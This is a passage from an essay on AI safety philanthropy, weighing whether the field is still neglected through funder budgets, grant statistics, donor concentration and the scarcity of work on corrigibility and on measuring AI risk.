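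The same reasoning can now favour other risks. Coefficient gives AI safety roughly six times as much as biosecurity, so on these figures alone an extra dollar would do more good in biosecurity unless AI safety is at least six times as important. But governments also spend heavily on controlling disease, so one funder's budget doesn't show which field is more neglected. Someone who began working on AI risk because it was neglected still has reason to check whether that has changed.

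### The parts that are still neglected

Coefficient Giving says that staff time, more than money, now limits its work, and that there are more promising projects than people to run them. It has cut its procedures so far that it approved a $10 million grant 12 days after the first conversation. Its *Project Tailwind*, an appeal for people to found new organisations, says that nobody is working on some basic problems. It compares AI with aviation, which has certification authorities and accident investigators, and with finance, which has independent auditors.

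A funder looking for applicants has an obvious reason to say this, but it is consistent with the other evidence. Some safety fellowships accept fewer than 3% of applicants, so beginners don't seem to be scarce. The field is probably short of people with enough experience to lead a team. Without them, more money may achieve less than the logarithmic rule predicts.

Money is still short for some small projects. Manifund reports that a $1 million funding round in 2026 attracted 581 applications. Reviewers endorsed 91, but the money paid for only 33. Another fund supports research on corrigibility, the property of an AI system that lets people correct it or shut it down. Its first round had more than 100 applicants and gave eight of them $132,000 in total. Larger funders may support similar work under other names, but $132,000 is very little for a problem central to the dispute over whether people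 could keep control of superintelligence.

Independent funding is scarce too. Coefficient accounts for more than half of the expected giving on Manifund's list. Dustin Moskovitz, one of Coefficient's two main donors, also provides nearly half the money for the main 2026 round of the Survival and Flourishing Fund, another large funder on the list. The second-largest funder is the OpenAI Foundation, which owns a large stake in OpenAI. When Coefficient invests in AI companies, it normally donates the shares to a malaria charity so that it doesn't profit from the policies it supports.

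A funder can influence a field by choosing whom to support, even without any financial interest in it. Coefficient's largest AI safety grant, $160 million, went to Resolution, a new research organisation led by Geoffrey Irving, who has put the chance of human extinction at about one half. It makes sense to hire someone who takes a danger seriously to work on preventing it. But if the same few donors fund most of the research, the researchers' errors are less likely to be independent, so a second study adds less evidence to the first. An extra dollar may therefore do more good if it pays sceptics, or people with no stake in the answer, to check the main findings.

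Most safety money also goes to making AI systems safer or to training people, not to finding out how large the risk is. In the 2025 staff count, AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers, had the equivalent of three full-time employees. Coefficient has since approved $68 million over three years for Epoch AI, but Epoch mainly measures how fast AI is improving, which is only part of the question. Some missing studies would be cheap by comparison, such as tests of question formats and checks on old multi-step predictions about technology. The argument for more study is stronger for this kind of work than for AI safety as a whole, provided the results would change what someone does.
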